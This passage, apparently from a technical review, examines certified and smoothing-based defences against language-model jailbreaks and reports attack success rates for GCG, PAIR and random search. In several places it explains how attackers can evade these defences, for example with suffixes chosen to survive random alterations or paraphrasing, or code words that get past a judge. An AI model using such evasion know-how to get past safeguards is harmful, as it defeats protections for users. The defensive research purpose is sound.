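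Robey and colleagues tried an attack of this kind, but changing characters also changes how the text splits into tokens, so the copies have different lengths and their gradients can't be averaged. They altered random tokens instead, ran GCG against that substitute, and tried the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM. The suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the suffixes were optimised against a different kind of alteration. Chen and colleagues later got past SmoothLLM on about a third of requests with their stronger white-box attack.

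Robey and colleagues also argue that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because GCG needs a gradient and a vote over randomly altered text doesn't have one. But random search and PAIR work without gradients, and Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran both against SmoothLLM in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 48.7 percent of the time, and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded 37.3 percent of the time.

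Even these figures are probably too low. When Ji and colleagues made random-search prompts for the undefended Vicuna and reused them on SmoothLLM, 57.3 percent worked. An attacker who knows the defence can also reuse such prompts, so a search that reached only 37.3 percent was not a strong test.

### Voting over paraphrases

Random typos also make it harder for the model to answer harmless questions. SemanticSmooth, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, therefore has a language model rewrite each copy of the prompt in a way that should keep its meaning. The seven kinds of rewriting are correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The chat model responds to ten rewritten copies, and the vote works as in SmoothLLM.

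The best kind of rewriting depends on the prompt. Correcting spelling changes most of a gibberish suffix but little of a fluent role-play. A summary may drop the fictional story that made the role-play work, but it also loses details that an honest user wanted. Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the kind of rewriting for each prompt, rewarding it when the model refused a jailbreak or answered an ordinary question correctly.

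With this network, the success rate of attacks made for the undefended Vicuna fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent for GCG, from 93.7 to 22.0 percent for PAIR, and from 94.7 to 28.7 percent for random search. The network had been trained on other examples of GCG and PAIR attacks, so those two results may overstate how well it handles new methods. PAIR's success rate rose to 36.0 percent when it attacked the defended model directly.

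SemanticSmooth reduced answer quality much less than SmoothLLM did. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna won 86.9 percent of comparisons without a defence, 84.4 percent with SemanticSmooth, and 58.7 percent with SmoothLLM's random replacements. Llama-2's win rate fell further with SemanticSmooth, from 90.4 to 81.9 percent. Ji and colleagues think this is because Llama-2 was worse at following the rewriting instructions.

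The main drawback is the extra computation. On one graphics chip, an undefended response took 0.7 seconds on average, SmoothLLM took 7.8 seconds and SemanticSmooth took 51, since the model has to write ten new prompts as well as ten responses. With four chips in parallel, SemanticSmooth took 3.4 seconds. The company has to run the vote on every prompt from every user. Finding a GCG suffix takes far more runs of the model than one vote, as defenders sometimes point out, but an attacker only has to find a reusable suffix once.

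Ji and colleagues support SemanticSmooth with experiments but no proof. A smoothing certificate would be hard to obtain because it would require a formula for how much the altered copies of the original prompt overlap with those of the attacked prompt. Nobody has such a formula for paraphrases written by a language model, and the attacker's text can influence the paraphrases because the model reads it while writing them.

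Some evidence also suggests that paraphrasing can preserve an attack. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the gibberish suffix in only 17. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as a request to answer in a particular format or programming language. Ji and colleagues then showed people a response to one GCG prompt, a paraphrase of that prompt, and a paraphrase of another prompt with the same request but a different suffix. People picked the matching paraphrase 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Some suffixes therefore seem to carry a meaning that the model can recover, and an attacker could look for ones whose meaning survives paraphrasing.

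### Disrupting the prompt and then repairing it

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. Their system first damages each copy by changing random characters or words, then has a language model repair it with one of SemanticSmooth's seven kinds of rewriting. The damage should break the attack, and the repair should give the chat model normal text to read. If most of the responses are refusals, the system returns one of those refusals. Otherwise, the chat model answers the original question instead of an altered copy, which helps preserve quality.

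An older method, self-denoised smoothing, also hides random words and has the model fill them in. Its inventors designed it to classify short texts and, as Pratap and colleagues note, do not claim a certificate against jailbreaks.

The table shows the results Lin and colleagues report for Vicuna-7B. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. In the third, PAIR attacked the defended model directly. The last column is accuracy on a test of following precise instructions.

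| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR, adapted | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | n/a | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 19.3% |

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing does slightly better than SemanticSmooth in every column. Erase-and-check stops more of the PAIR attacks but also rejects many ordinary prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded 38 percent of the time against disrupt-and-rectify smoothing. A response took 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 0.7 seconds with a single run.

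Lin and colleagues did no white-box test because, they said, their defence has no gradient. The 22 percent for adapted PAIR therefore comes from one black-box attack, and a stronger attack might do better.

The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about voting. If $\alpha$ is the chance that one altered copy leads to a refusal, the vote fails with a probability of at most $\delta$ whenever

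$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. To succeed 95 percent of the time, the defender needs an $\alpha$ of about 89 percent with ten copies, or 62 percent with 100.

The theorem is correct, but Lin and colleagues are wrong to call it tight. By the exact coin-flip formula, an $\alpha$ of 70 percent already gives a 95 percent success rate with ten copies. With five copies, the theorem would require an $\alpha$ above 100 percent, so it can't guarantee a 95 percent success rate for any attack.

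A bigger problem is that the theorem takes $\alpha$ as given. It applies to any vote over independent trials and contains nothing about language models or jailbreaks. To connect it to the defence, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals become more likely at some minimum rate $L$ as the share $q$ of altered text grows:

$$\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$$

They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, and this inequality requires the chance of refusal to rise at least that fast. They don't prove that it does. They also don't prove that repairing the text increases $L$, which is how they explain why the method beats SmoothLLM. They argue that the repair changes the prompt further and so damages the attack more. That is plausible for gibberish, but the repair could also restore an attack that the typos had broken. Full restoration seems uncommon,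 since the repaired prompts in their examples differ considerably from the originals.

### Who can check the condition?

Pratap and colleagues distinguish defences whose guarantees have a precise, checkable condition from those that rest on experiments and leave their assumptions implicit. SemanticSmooth rests on experiments. SmoothLLM and disrupt-and-rectify smoothing have theorems with explicit conditions, which developers can test on any attack they already have. For a known GCG suffix, they can easily alter the prompt a few thousand times and measure $\alpha$. The formulas then give the number of copies needed to stop that suffix, which is useful against people who reuse published attacks.

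The developer can't run this test on a suffix that an attacker hasn't written yet, but the attacker can run it on candidate suffixes and keep one that still works after the alterations. For that suffix, $\alpha$ is low and neither theorem gives any protection.

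## Can a guarantee cover the text a model generates?

A guarantee can cover generated text, but it has to be narrower than "every response will be safe". SmoothLLM votes on full responses, and its theorem assumes that attacks are fragile. Without such an assumption, a proof has to cover whatever the model might write after the worst permitted change to the input. The clearest results so far concern small changes to a picture and assistants with a narrow job.

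### Why text is harder to certify than a label

Altered copies of a prompt rarely produce the same response word for word, so a plain vote has no majority. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{1351}$ responses of 300 tokens, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that treating each one as a separate class makes smoothing useless.

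A developer could take a vote on each token in turn. The model predicts the first token for each altered copy of the prompt, the most common prediction joins the response, and the process repeats for the next token. If no permitted change to the prompt can alter the first winner, then every attacked prompt leads to the same first token, and a certificate for the second token applies as well. But the guarantee ends at the first vote close enough that an attacker could change the winner, because changing one token changes the probabilities of all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes this as the basic obstacle, though it studies attackers who tamper with training data instead of prompts. Close votes are common in ordinary writing. For example, "Yes" and "Certainly" may be equally good openings, and an attacker who switches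 one for the other does no harm.

It makes more sense to vote on a judge's verdict, such as harmful or harmless. The usual certificates then apply to the chat model and the judge treated as a single system.

Such a certificate bounds the share of harmless responses over many noisy copies of the input, but a user sees only one response. Suppose a user sends a harmful request with a picture, and 99 percent of the responses to noisy copies of the picture are harmless. At a noise level of 0.5, the certificate for pictures guarantees that at least 63 percent are still harmless after a change of size 1. The certificate holds because the majority is still harmless. But if the system adds noise once and returns the result, up to 37 percent of its responses could be harmful, and an attacker who asks three times could get at least one harmful response about 75 percent of the time.

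A developer who wants 99 percent of responses to be harmless even after the attack needs

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{e}{s}\Big) \ge 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \le s\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - 2.33\big)$$

where $e$ is the size of the change and $s$ the noise level. If all of 10,000 noisy copies lead to harmless responses, the certified radius at $s = 0.5$ is 1.6 for a majority but only 0.44 for 99 percent. The system can avoid this loss by running the whole vote for each user and returning a response from the winning side. Everything then depends on the judge.

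### Certifying the opening or the finished response

Chen and colleagues describe two ways to certify a chat model itself instead of a detector in front of it. One is to prove that the model won't begin its response with "Sure", the opening that most search-based attacks are designed to produce. The smoothed score is the average probability of beginning with anything else, and the threshold is $1 - 1/|\mathcal{V}|$, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If "Sure" has a probability below $1/|\mathcal{V}|$, some other token is more likely, so a model that always picks the most likely token won't pick "Sure".

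They object that the certificate covers only attacks that aim for that word. An attacker who knows about the certificate can choose a different target, such as the start of a numbered list.

The methods that work on text also cannot reach the threshold. If the defender masks each token with probability $b$, the guaranteed score after $d$ changed tokens is at most $b^d$. For one changed token and $b = 0.25$, this limit is 25 percent, while the threshold for a 32,000-token vocabulary is 99.997 percent.

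The more general option is to let the model finish and have a judge $\mathcal{O}$ rate the response, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The smoothed score is then the share of safe responses over the altered prompts $z$:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{O}(f(z))\big]$$

The same formula could certify that a model's code runs or that its arithmetic is correct, given a suitable judge. But the bound is again at most $b^d$, even if every response to the altered copies of the original prompt is safe. With $b = 0.25$ and two changed tokens, the formula can guarantee only that at least 6 percent of responses are safe, which is too few to be useful.

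A filter can work with such a small number because it rejects a prompt when as few as 1 in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful, but a chat model's responses have to be safe nearly every time. A developer could apply the filter's rule to the chat model and refuse whenever as few as 1 in 22,000 altered prompts leads to a refusal, but that would use the chat model as a very slow detector. Chen and colleagues call certifying the detector an "ad hoc workaround". They expect better bounds for generation to require further assumptions about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

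### When the judge is wrong

Judges make mistakes, so the share of responses judged harmless, $q$, may differ from the true share, $p$. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless responses at the same rate $\varepsilon$:

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the judge calls 90 percent of responses harmless and is wrong 5 percent of the time, the true share of harmless responses is 94 percent. Under this assumption, $p$ is at least as large as $q$ whenever $q$ is above one half and $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The developer can therefore put $q$ into the formula for the radius without knowing the judge's error rate, as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

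That conclusion depends on the two error rates being equal, and there is little reason to expect this. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless response but misses 40 percent of harmful ones. If half the responses are harmful, the judge is right 80 percent of the time but calls 70 percent of the responses harmless. At a noise level of 0.5, the formula then gives a radius of 0.26, even though the true share of 50 percent supports no certificate.

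An attacker can also make the errors more frequent. For example, code words got harmful responses past the response classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system. A certificate for the combined system still holds in such a case, but it guarantees only that the judge will classify most responses as harmless.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows how to bound a judge's error rate from a test sample, even if the developer chooses the judge after looking at that sample. The bound holds only if the chat model, its settings and its system prompt stay the same after the test, and future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. The sample may include known attacks, but an attacker who searches for a new one is drawing from a different distribution, so the bound no longer applies.

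As with SmoothLLM, a reliable judge would make the vote unnecessary, because the developer could withhold every response the judge labels harmful. The developer would need to generate only one response instead of thousands, and the method would work however much the attacker changes the prompt. The remaining failures would be the judge's errors, which voting doesn't remove.

Smoothing is more useful when nobody can tell from an output alone whether it is right. Seferis and colleagues give the example of a household robot that chooses among commands such as driving forward or opening its gripper. Each command is correct in some situations, so a judge has nothing to block, but a vote over noisy copies of the camera picture can certify that small changes to the picture won't change the command. For open-ended answers, Seferis and colleagues have a language model group the responses by meaning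 and return one from the largest group.

### Small changes to a picture

Seferis and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images, using harmful requests from Qi and colleagues (2023). They added noise to the picture but not the text, and used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to judge each response. The certificate covers every change to the picture within an $\ell_2$ radius and guarantees that most responses would still be judged harmless. Some requests got no certificate because the model answered them harmfully most of the time even without an attack.

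Their main aim was to reduce the number of runs. Smoothing normally takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies, each of which needs a full response here. For inputs on which the vote is usually clear, they estimate how the average radius with $n$ copies compares with the radius from an unlimited number:

$$\frac{r_n}{r_\infty} \approx 1 - \frac{1.64\, z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At their confidence level of 99.9 percent, $z$ is about 3.29, so 100 copies should give 46 percent of the full radius, 1,000 copies 83 percent and 10,000 copies 95 percent. This agreed fairly well with the experiments, where 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. On four graphics chips, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary response. These times depend on processing the copies in parallel, which Seferis and colleagues note may not be possible on a service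 where other users' requests fill the same batches.

They say this needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with "minimal loss". Half the radius is a substantial loss, though a developer who can't wait 38 seconds for each response may accept it.

The radii are also too small to cover the attack that the requests came from. At a noise level of 0.5, the radius can't exceed 1.6 with 10,000 copies or 0.75 with 100, while the attack could change the panda photograph by up to about 24. Seferis and colleagues certified the unaltered picture against much smaller changes, although they write of "provably defending" against such attacks. Even within the radius, the certificate holds only if the text stays the same, and a user who can alter the picture can usually rewrite the text too.

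### Hiding parts of the prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* applies smoothing to the text of the prompt. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, separates the user's message from the parts an attacker can't edit, such as the chat template and the developer's instructions. Each copy of the prompt keeps the fixed parts and a random selection of the message's tokens. The system stops the model from attending to the other tokens but doesn't delete them, so the visible tokens keep their positions in the sequence. Ordinary chat models perform poorly on such partial text, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from it.

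Each copy produces a decision to refuse or comply, and the method takes the majority decision. It certifies that decision against attackers who replace a limited number of the message's tokens. If the model complies, the certificate doesn't cover the text it writes.

With 70 percent of the tokens kept, the success rate of GCG fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. The rate for TAP fell from 68.9 to 0.8 percent, and the rate for AutoDAN from 72.1 to 1.5 percent. A version of the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 and a check for typical refusal phrases were used to judge the responses. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5 to 94.1 percent. The paper labels this measure MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. However, another of its tables lists MMLU accuracy as 67.9 percent in the same setting, so it is unclear what the 94.1 percent refers to.

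These are measurements, and the proved radius is a separate matter. The paper reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens for the GCG prompts, using 100,000 copies per prompt. Its own proof doesn't support that figure. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. An attack can move at most a share $1-\rho$ of the votes from one side to the other, which changes the winner's lead by up to twice that amount. The decision is therefore safe if

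$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho)$$

The proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$, where the threshold is lower by 1.

The weaker condition fails in a simple case. Suppose a classifier votes to refuse unless a copy of the prompt contains one particular trigger word. Every copy of the original prompt gets a vote to refuse, so the lead is 1. With 70 percent of the tokens kept, $\rho$ for a single change is 0.3, and the published condition requires a lead of only 0.4, which the prompt meets. If an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, the trigger appears in 70 percent of the copies, and the majority votes to comply.

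The table compares the reported radii with the most that the correct condition allows, even for a perfect classifier.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest provable radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

At the recommended setting of 70 percent, the method can't certify a single changed token. With 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent confidence, the published condition allows at most seven changed tokens, not 14.6. A threshold below a majority would permit larger radii, as it does for filters, but would cause more false alarms.

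The drop in attack success may still be real, but the evidence for it is empirical, as it is for any defence without a proof. Randomized defences have looked strong before because their noise hampered the attacker's search.

### Adding noise to token embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Gaussian noise works on these numbers as it does on pixels. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines this noise with a random selection of tokens. Its certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move. A count of tokens alone doesn't distinguish a swap for a near-synonym from a swap for an unrelated word.

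To handle suffixes, the method pads the prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens, which an attacker's suffix then replaces. The suffix can contain any tokens, as long as it fits within that length.

The finer measure helps most against small changes, but an attacker writing a suffix has no reason to keep the changes small. Let $D$ be the distance from the dummy's embedding to the furthest token in the vocabulary. Replacing 20 dummies can then move the input by up to $D\sqrt{20}$, or about $4.5D$. To cover a change that large with Gaussian noise alone, the noise level would have to be about $1.2D$, even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same result. At that level, even the best method of telling the dummy from the furthest token would be wrong about a third of the time. The noise would in effect hide the suffix, as erase-and-check does by deleting it. Selecting tokens at random reduces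 the noise needed, but only by hiding some tokens completely.

### Guarantees for randomly drawn attacks

Some researchers certify how often a model is safe on prompts from a known random source, rather than in the worst case. *Lumos* (2025) used 50 randomly drawn jailbreaks for each of ten prompts and computed bounds on the share of safe output. The lower and upper bounds averaged 39 and 90 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 52 and 76 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On three of the ten prompts, the lower bound was zero for both models. Like the bound on a judge's errors, these bounds don't cover an attacker who searches for a new jailbreak.

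Even for one fixed prompt, nobody can calculate the exact probability of a harmful response, because there are too many possible responses to add up. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling from a safety-tuned model usually gives a lower bound of zero, since harmful responses are rare. Its method steers the model towards harmful text and corrects for the steering, which raises the lower bound while keeping it valid. A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but proving that it is safe requires an upper bound.

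### Bounding off-topic text for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the probability of a different kind of unwanted output, off-topic text. The bound holds for prompts of any length or wording. It is meant for assistants with a limited job, such as a health chatbot that shouldn't help anyone commit tax fraud.

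Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model $L$ writes the responses. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted domain, checks them. When $L$ has written a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the system compares the probabilities that the two models give to it, and returns the response only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

The developer chooses $k$, the number of doublings per token by which the probability $L$ gives a response may exceed the guide's. If the response fails the test, $L$ generates another, up to $T$ times. If none passes, the system declines to answer. The guide is not given the prompt, so the attacker can affect $G(y)$ only through the response.

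To derive the bound, take any one text $y$. On a single attempt, $L$ writes it with probability $L(y \mid x)$. If $y$ fails the test, the system never returns it. If $y$ passes, rearranging the test gives $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. Either way, the chance that this attempt returns $y$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and there are at most $T$ attempts. For the whole system $M$,

$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

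The right-hand side of the bound doesn't contain the prompt, so the bound covers suffixes, role-plays and attacks that nobody has invented yet. A successful jailbreak makes $L$ much more likely to write the forbidden text, which raises the ratio in the test, so the text is rejected. The forbidden text can pass only if the prompt makes $L$ unlikely to write it.

As an invented example, let $T = 1$ and $k = 4$, which makes the factor 16 per token, and take a 20-token sentence about tax fraud. If a medical guide gives the sentence's tokens an average probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound is $(16/1{,}000)^{20}$, or about $10^{-36}$. For a 20-token medical sentence whose tokens average 1 in 10, the bound is $(16/10)^{20}$, which is above 1 and so restricts nothing.

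Emde and colleagues tested this on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. With $k$ set so that the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic samples, 95 percent of the off-topic samples in all three tests had a bound below $10^{-10}$. Bringing the bound below $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic sample in the medical test meant rejecting 15 percent of on-topic ones. At this setting, the model picked the right answer and the system accepted that answer's text for 66.7 percent of questions, compared with 73.4 percent for the unrestricted model. With a bound of $10^{-10}$, the share was 47.7 percent.

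The method generates up to $T$ responses and runs a small model on each, with no need for noisy copies. Using the guide alone would be even safer, but the guide is far too weak to answer questions well.

The bound's main weakness is that it applies to each text separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service that handles ten requests a second and tolerates one unwanted response a year could require a bound of about $10^{-9}$. That is right for a single text. But if a thousand different off-topic texts were all at the limit, the service could produce about a thousand of them a year, and advice on tax fraud can be phrased in far more than a thousand ways.

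Adding up the bounds for all off-topic texts of length $N$ gives

$$\sum_{y} T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) = T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot P_G(\text{off-topic text of length } N)$$

In the example above, $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{24}$. The sum is therefore small only if the guide's chance of writing any off-topic text of that length is far below 1 in $10^{24}$, which nobody could confirm by sampling. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and check a finite collection of off-topic texts instead. The bounds are proved only for those texts, and applying them to other off-topic texts is an extrapolation.

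The guide also evaluates a response without its question. A guide for a tax assistant would accept "once a year" as an answer to how often to shower, because it is a sensible answer to how often to file a tax return. A small guide also can't reliably tell a true statement from its opposite if the two use similar words, so a medical assistant could still give dangerous medical advice. Emde and colleagues say that the method probably can't align a model and can only keep it from discussing subjects outside its domain.

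That can be very useful for a narrow assistant. Permitted and forbidden texts use different vocabulary, a developer can collect training data that contains almost nothing forbidden, and the range of good answers is small enough for a guide to assign them high probability without seeing the question. A general assistant has none of these advantages. Its guide would have to be trained on chemistry, programming and crime fiction, and would then assign weapon instructions about the same probability per token as a legitimate chemistry answer. At 1 in 10 per token, the bound for the weapon instructions is above 1, as it was for the permitted medical sentence. A smaller $k$ would tighten the bound, but the system would then reject the chemistry answer too.

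## What can certificates over small changes not reach?

Certificates over small changes don't cover a harmful request that someone has reworded, put inside a story or spread over a long conversation. Even for small changes, better detectors would not remove every limit, because a single edit can turn a harmful request into a harmless one and a smoothing proof uses very little information about the model. Several theorems show that whole classes of defence must sometimes fail, though each depends on strong assumptions.

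### When one word changes the meaning

"How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a process?" differ by one word, but the second is an ordinary question about closing a computer program. If a filter rejects the first question with a certified radius of 1, it must also reject the second. A correct filter therefore can't have a certified radius above 0 for a harmful request that becomes harmless when one word changes. Chen and colleagues make the same point with an example about a bomb and a cake.

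They turn the idea into a ceiling. Let $K(x)$ be the number of keywords in a request $x$, meaning the smallest number of words one has to change before an ideal judge changes its verdict. A filter that agrees with the judge then has a certified radius $R(x)$ of at most

$$R(x) \le K(x) - 1$$

On AdvBench, a standard collection of short harmful requests, this "human" ceiling averages 2.12 edited tokens, so a request has about three keywords. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius is 2.02, close to the ceiling. For edits to single characters, the ceiling is 4.04 and the certified radius with GPT-4o is 3.84.

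The ceiling is only an estimate, however, since the average radius of 2.76 with GPT-4o restoring the masked words is well above it. Chen and colleagues explain that their keyword count ignores grammar, which GPT-4o can use to work out a missing word. The filter may also reject some harmless requests that are one or two words away from harmful ones, which would make the certificates undesirable, though still valid. The absence of false alarms on standard chat questions doesn't rule this out, because few of those questions are so close to a harmful request.

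Longer requests leave more room between the ceiling and what smoothing can prove. The table gives Chen and colleagues' full results for repeated AdvBench requests, with Llama-3-8B as the detector:

| Copies of the request | Human ceiling | Limit from hidden keywords | Best average certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 7.96 | 6.84 |

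The ceiling rises steadily because an editor has to make every copy harmless. The middle column accounts for the chance that noise hides every keyword, leaving the detector nothing to recognise. With three keywords and a masking probability of 0.1, this happens in one masked copy in 1,000, so $p_A$ is at most 99.9 percent, just enough to certify two edits. With 15 keywords it almost never happens, but extra keywords soon stop helping because the masking bound has no term for the length of the prompt.

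Making a request longer by repeating it favours the certificate. The harm in a long, natural prompt may still depend on two or three words, and the certificate's ceiling is then as low as for a short prompt.

A defender can avoid many wrong rejections of harmless questions by certifying only against suffixes, which leave the harmful request intact. A filter that blocks only requests about weapons could also tolerate some wrong rejections of similarly worded questions, but a general assistant that refused to explain how to kill a computer process would annoy programmers every day.

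### Proofs that use more than the vote

An ordinary smoothing certificate uses only the smoothed score $p_A$ on the original input. The worst detector has the same score as the real one, so to prove more, the defender has to measure something else that rules out the worst detector.

For pictures, the worst classifier has a flat boundary, which also determines how steeply its smoothed score falls as the picture changes. At a noise level of 0.5 and a $p_A$ of 90 percent, the score would at first fall by about 0.35 per unit of distance. If the defender measures a slope of only 0.1, the real classifier can't have that boundary, and the provable radius is larger. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) computes certificates from both the score and its slope. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the gain has been small in practice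 and takes many samples.

Li and colleagues take a second vote instead, with a different kind of noise, such as noise that never exceeds a chosen size. A flat boundary near the picture would cause errors in this vote too. If there are none, the errors must lie further out. They prove that when a classifier makes no errors on a fixed share of the noisy copies, those with the least noise, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is at least

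$$r \ge 0.02\, s\sqrt{d}$$

Here $s$ is the noise level and $d$ is the number of pixel values. The formula holds only when $d$ is large enough, and its proof uses a modified form of Gaussian noise. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it gives about $7.8\,s$, twice what an ordinary certificate can reach with 100,000 copies. But the formula assumes the vote shares are known exactly, while a real defender has to estimate them. In experiments with 100,000 copies, the second vote still consistently increased the certified radius.

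A similar trick works for text, to a limited extent. Suppose a filter masks each token of a ten-token request with probability 0.25 and labels 72 percent of the masked copies harmful. The usual bound needs more than 75 percent to guarantee anything against one changed token, so it gives no guarantee here. But the defender can also group the copies by which tokens are hidden. Suppose that, for each of the ten positions, the filter labels as harmful at least 70 percent of the copies that hide it. Changing one token doesn't affect the copies that hide it, so the filter still labels at least $0.25 \times 0.70$, or 17.5 percent, of the attacked prompt's copies harmful.

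Sorting can't raise the guarantee above 25 percent, though, or above $b^d$ for $d$ changed tokens and a masking probability of $b$. All the other copies show at least one of the attacker's tokens, and the defender can't learn how the model will respond to those from measurements on the original prompt. The defender needs a fact about the model itself, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. That limit can't be strict everywhere, because some words ought to change the answer.

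### More pixels, smaller certified changes

Gaussian smoothing certifies an $\ell_2$ distance, but image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel value, which is an $\ell_\infty$ distance. If all $d$ values change by $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ distance is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ covers changes of only $r/\sqrt{d}$ per value. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers less than one brightness step per value. To cover the 16 steps that Qi and colleagues allowed in their altered panda photograph, the noise level would have to be above 6, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, even if 100,000 noisy copies all produced the same result.

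In 2020, three groups studied whether another kind of noise could do better than Gaussian noise. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that changes every pixel value independently. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all $d$ values and compares the sum with a cut-off. Noise of standard deviation $s$ spreads this sum by about $s\sqrt{d}$, while an attacker who raises every value by $\epsilon$ shifts it by $\epsilon d$. The shift is as large as the spread when $\epsilon$ is only $s/\sqrt{d}$, so for fixed vote shares the certified change per value must shrink at that rate. Gaussian noise already reaches this limit, up to a constant factor.

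*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise strong enough to protect every possible classifier against a fixed change per value must get stronger as the picture gets larger. A picture with four times as many pixels needs noise about twice as strong on nearly all of them. The most general result is in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), which covers any noise, even noise that depends on the picture, as long as the certificate uses only the vote shares.

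Li and colleagues' method falls outside that last condition because it uses a second vote. Its $\ell_2$ radius grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which cancels the shrinkage. At a noise level of 0.5, their formula would cover about 2.5 brightness steps per value, whatever the picture's size. A larger copy of the same photograph can also tolerate more noise, because averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels halves the noise. The theorems therefore don't show that a sharper photograph is harder to protect than a blurry one. But they help explain why certificates still fall far short of the changes that image attacks use, and this applies directly to chat models that accept pictures.

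The problem doesn't carry over to text in the same form. Text certificates measure distance by the number of edits ($\ell_0$), and Blum and colleagues note that suitable noise for that measure already exists. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more tokens, not as the prompt gets longer.

### Requests outside the set

Many jailbreaks change nearly every word, so no certificate over a few edits covers them. An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that noise can make such attacks more effective. It tested the in-context attack, which puts invented examples of a chatbot answering harmful requests before the real request. The attack failed on 66 percent of requests to the undefended Vicuna-7B. When the researchers randomly altered each prompt and had a diffusion model repair it, the attack failed on only 30 percent with masking and 16 percent with substitution. They suspect that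 the repair reworded the prompts in ways that made the request less obvious. The test gave the repaired prompts to the chat model without using the certified filter, but it shows that protection against odd strings may not help against readable ones.

The obvious remedy is a certificate over meaning, for a set such as

$$S(x) = \{x' : x' \text{ asks for the same help as } x\}$$

A proof would first need an exact rule for which prompts belong to the set. Anyone who had such a rule could use it as the filter and would not need a certificate.

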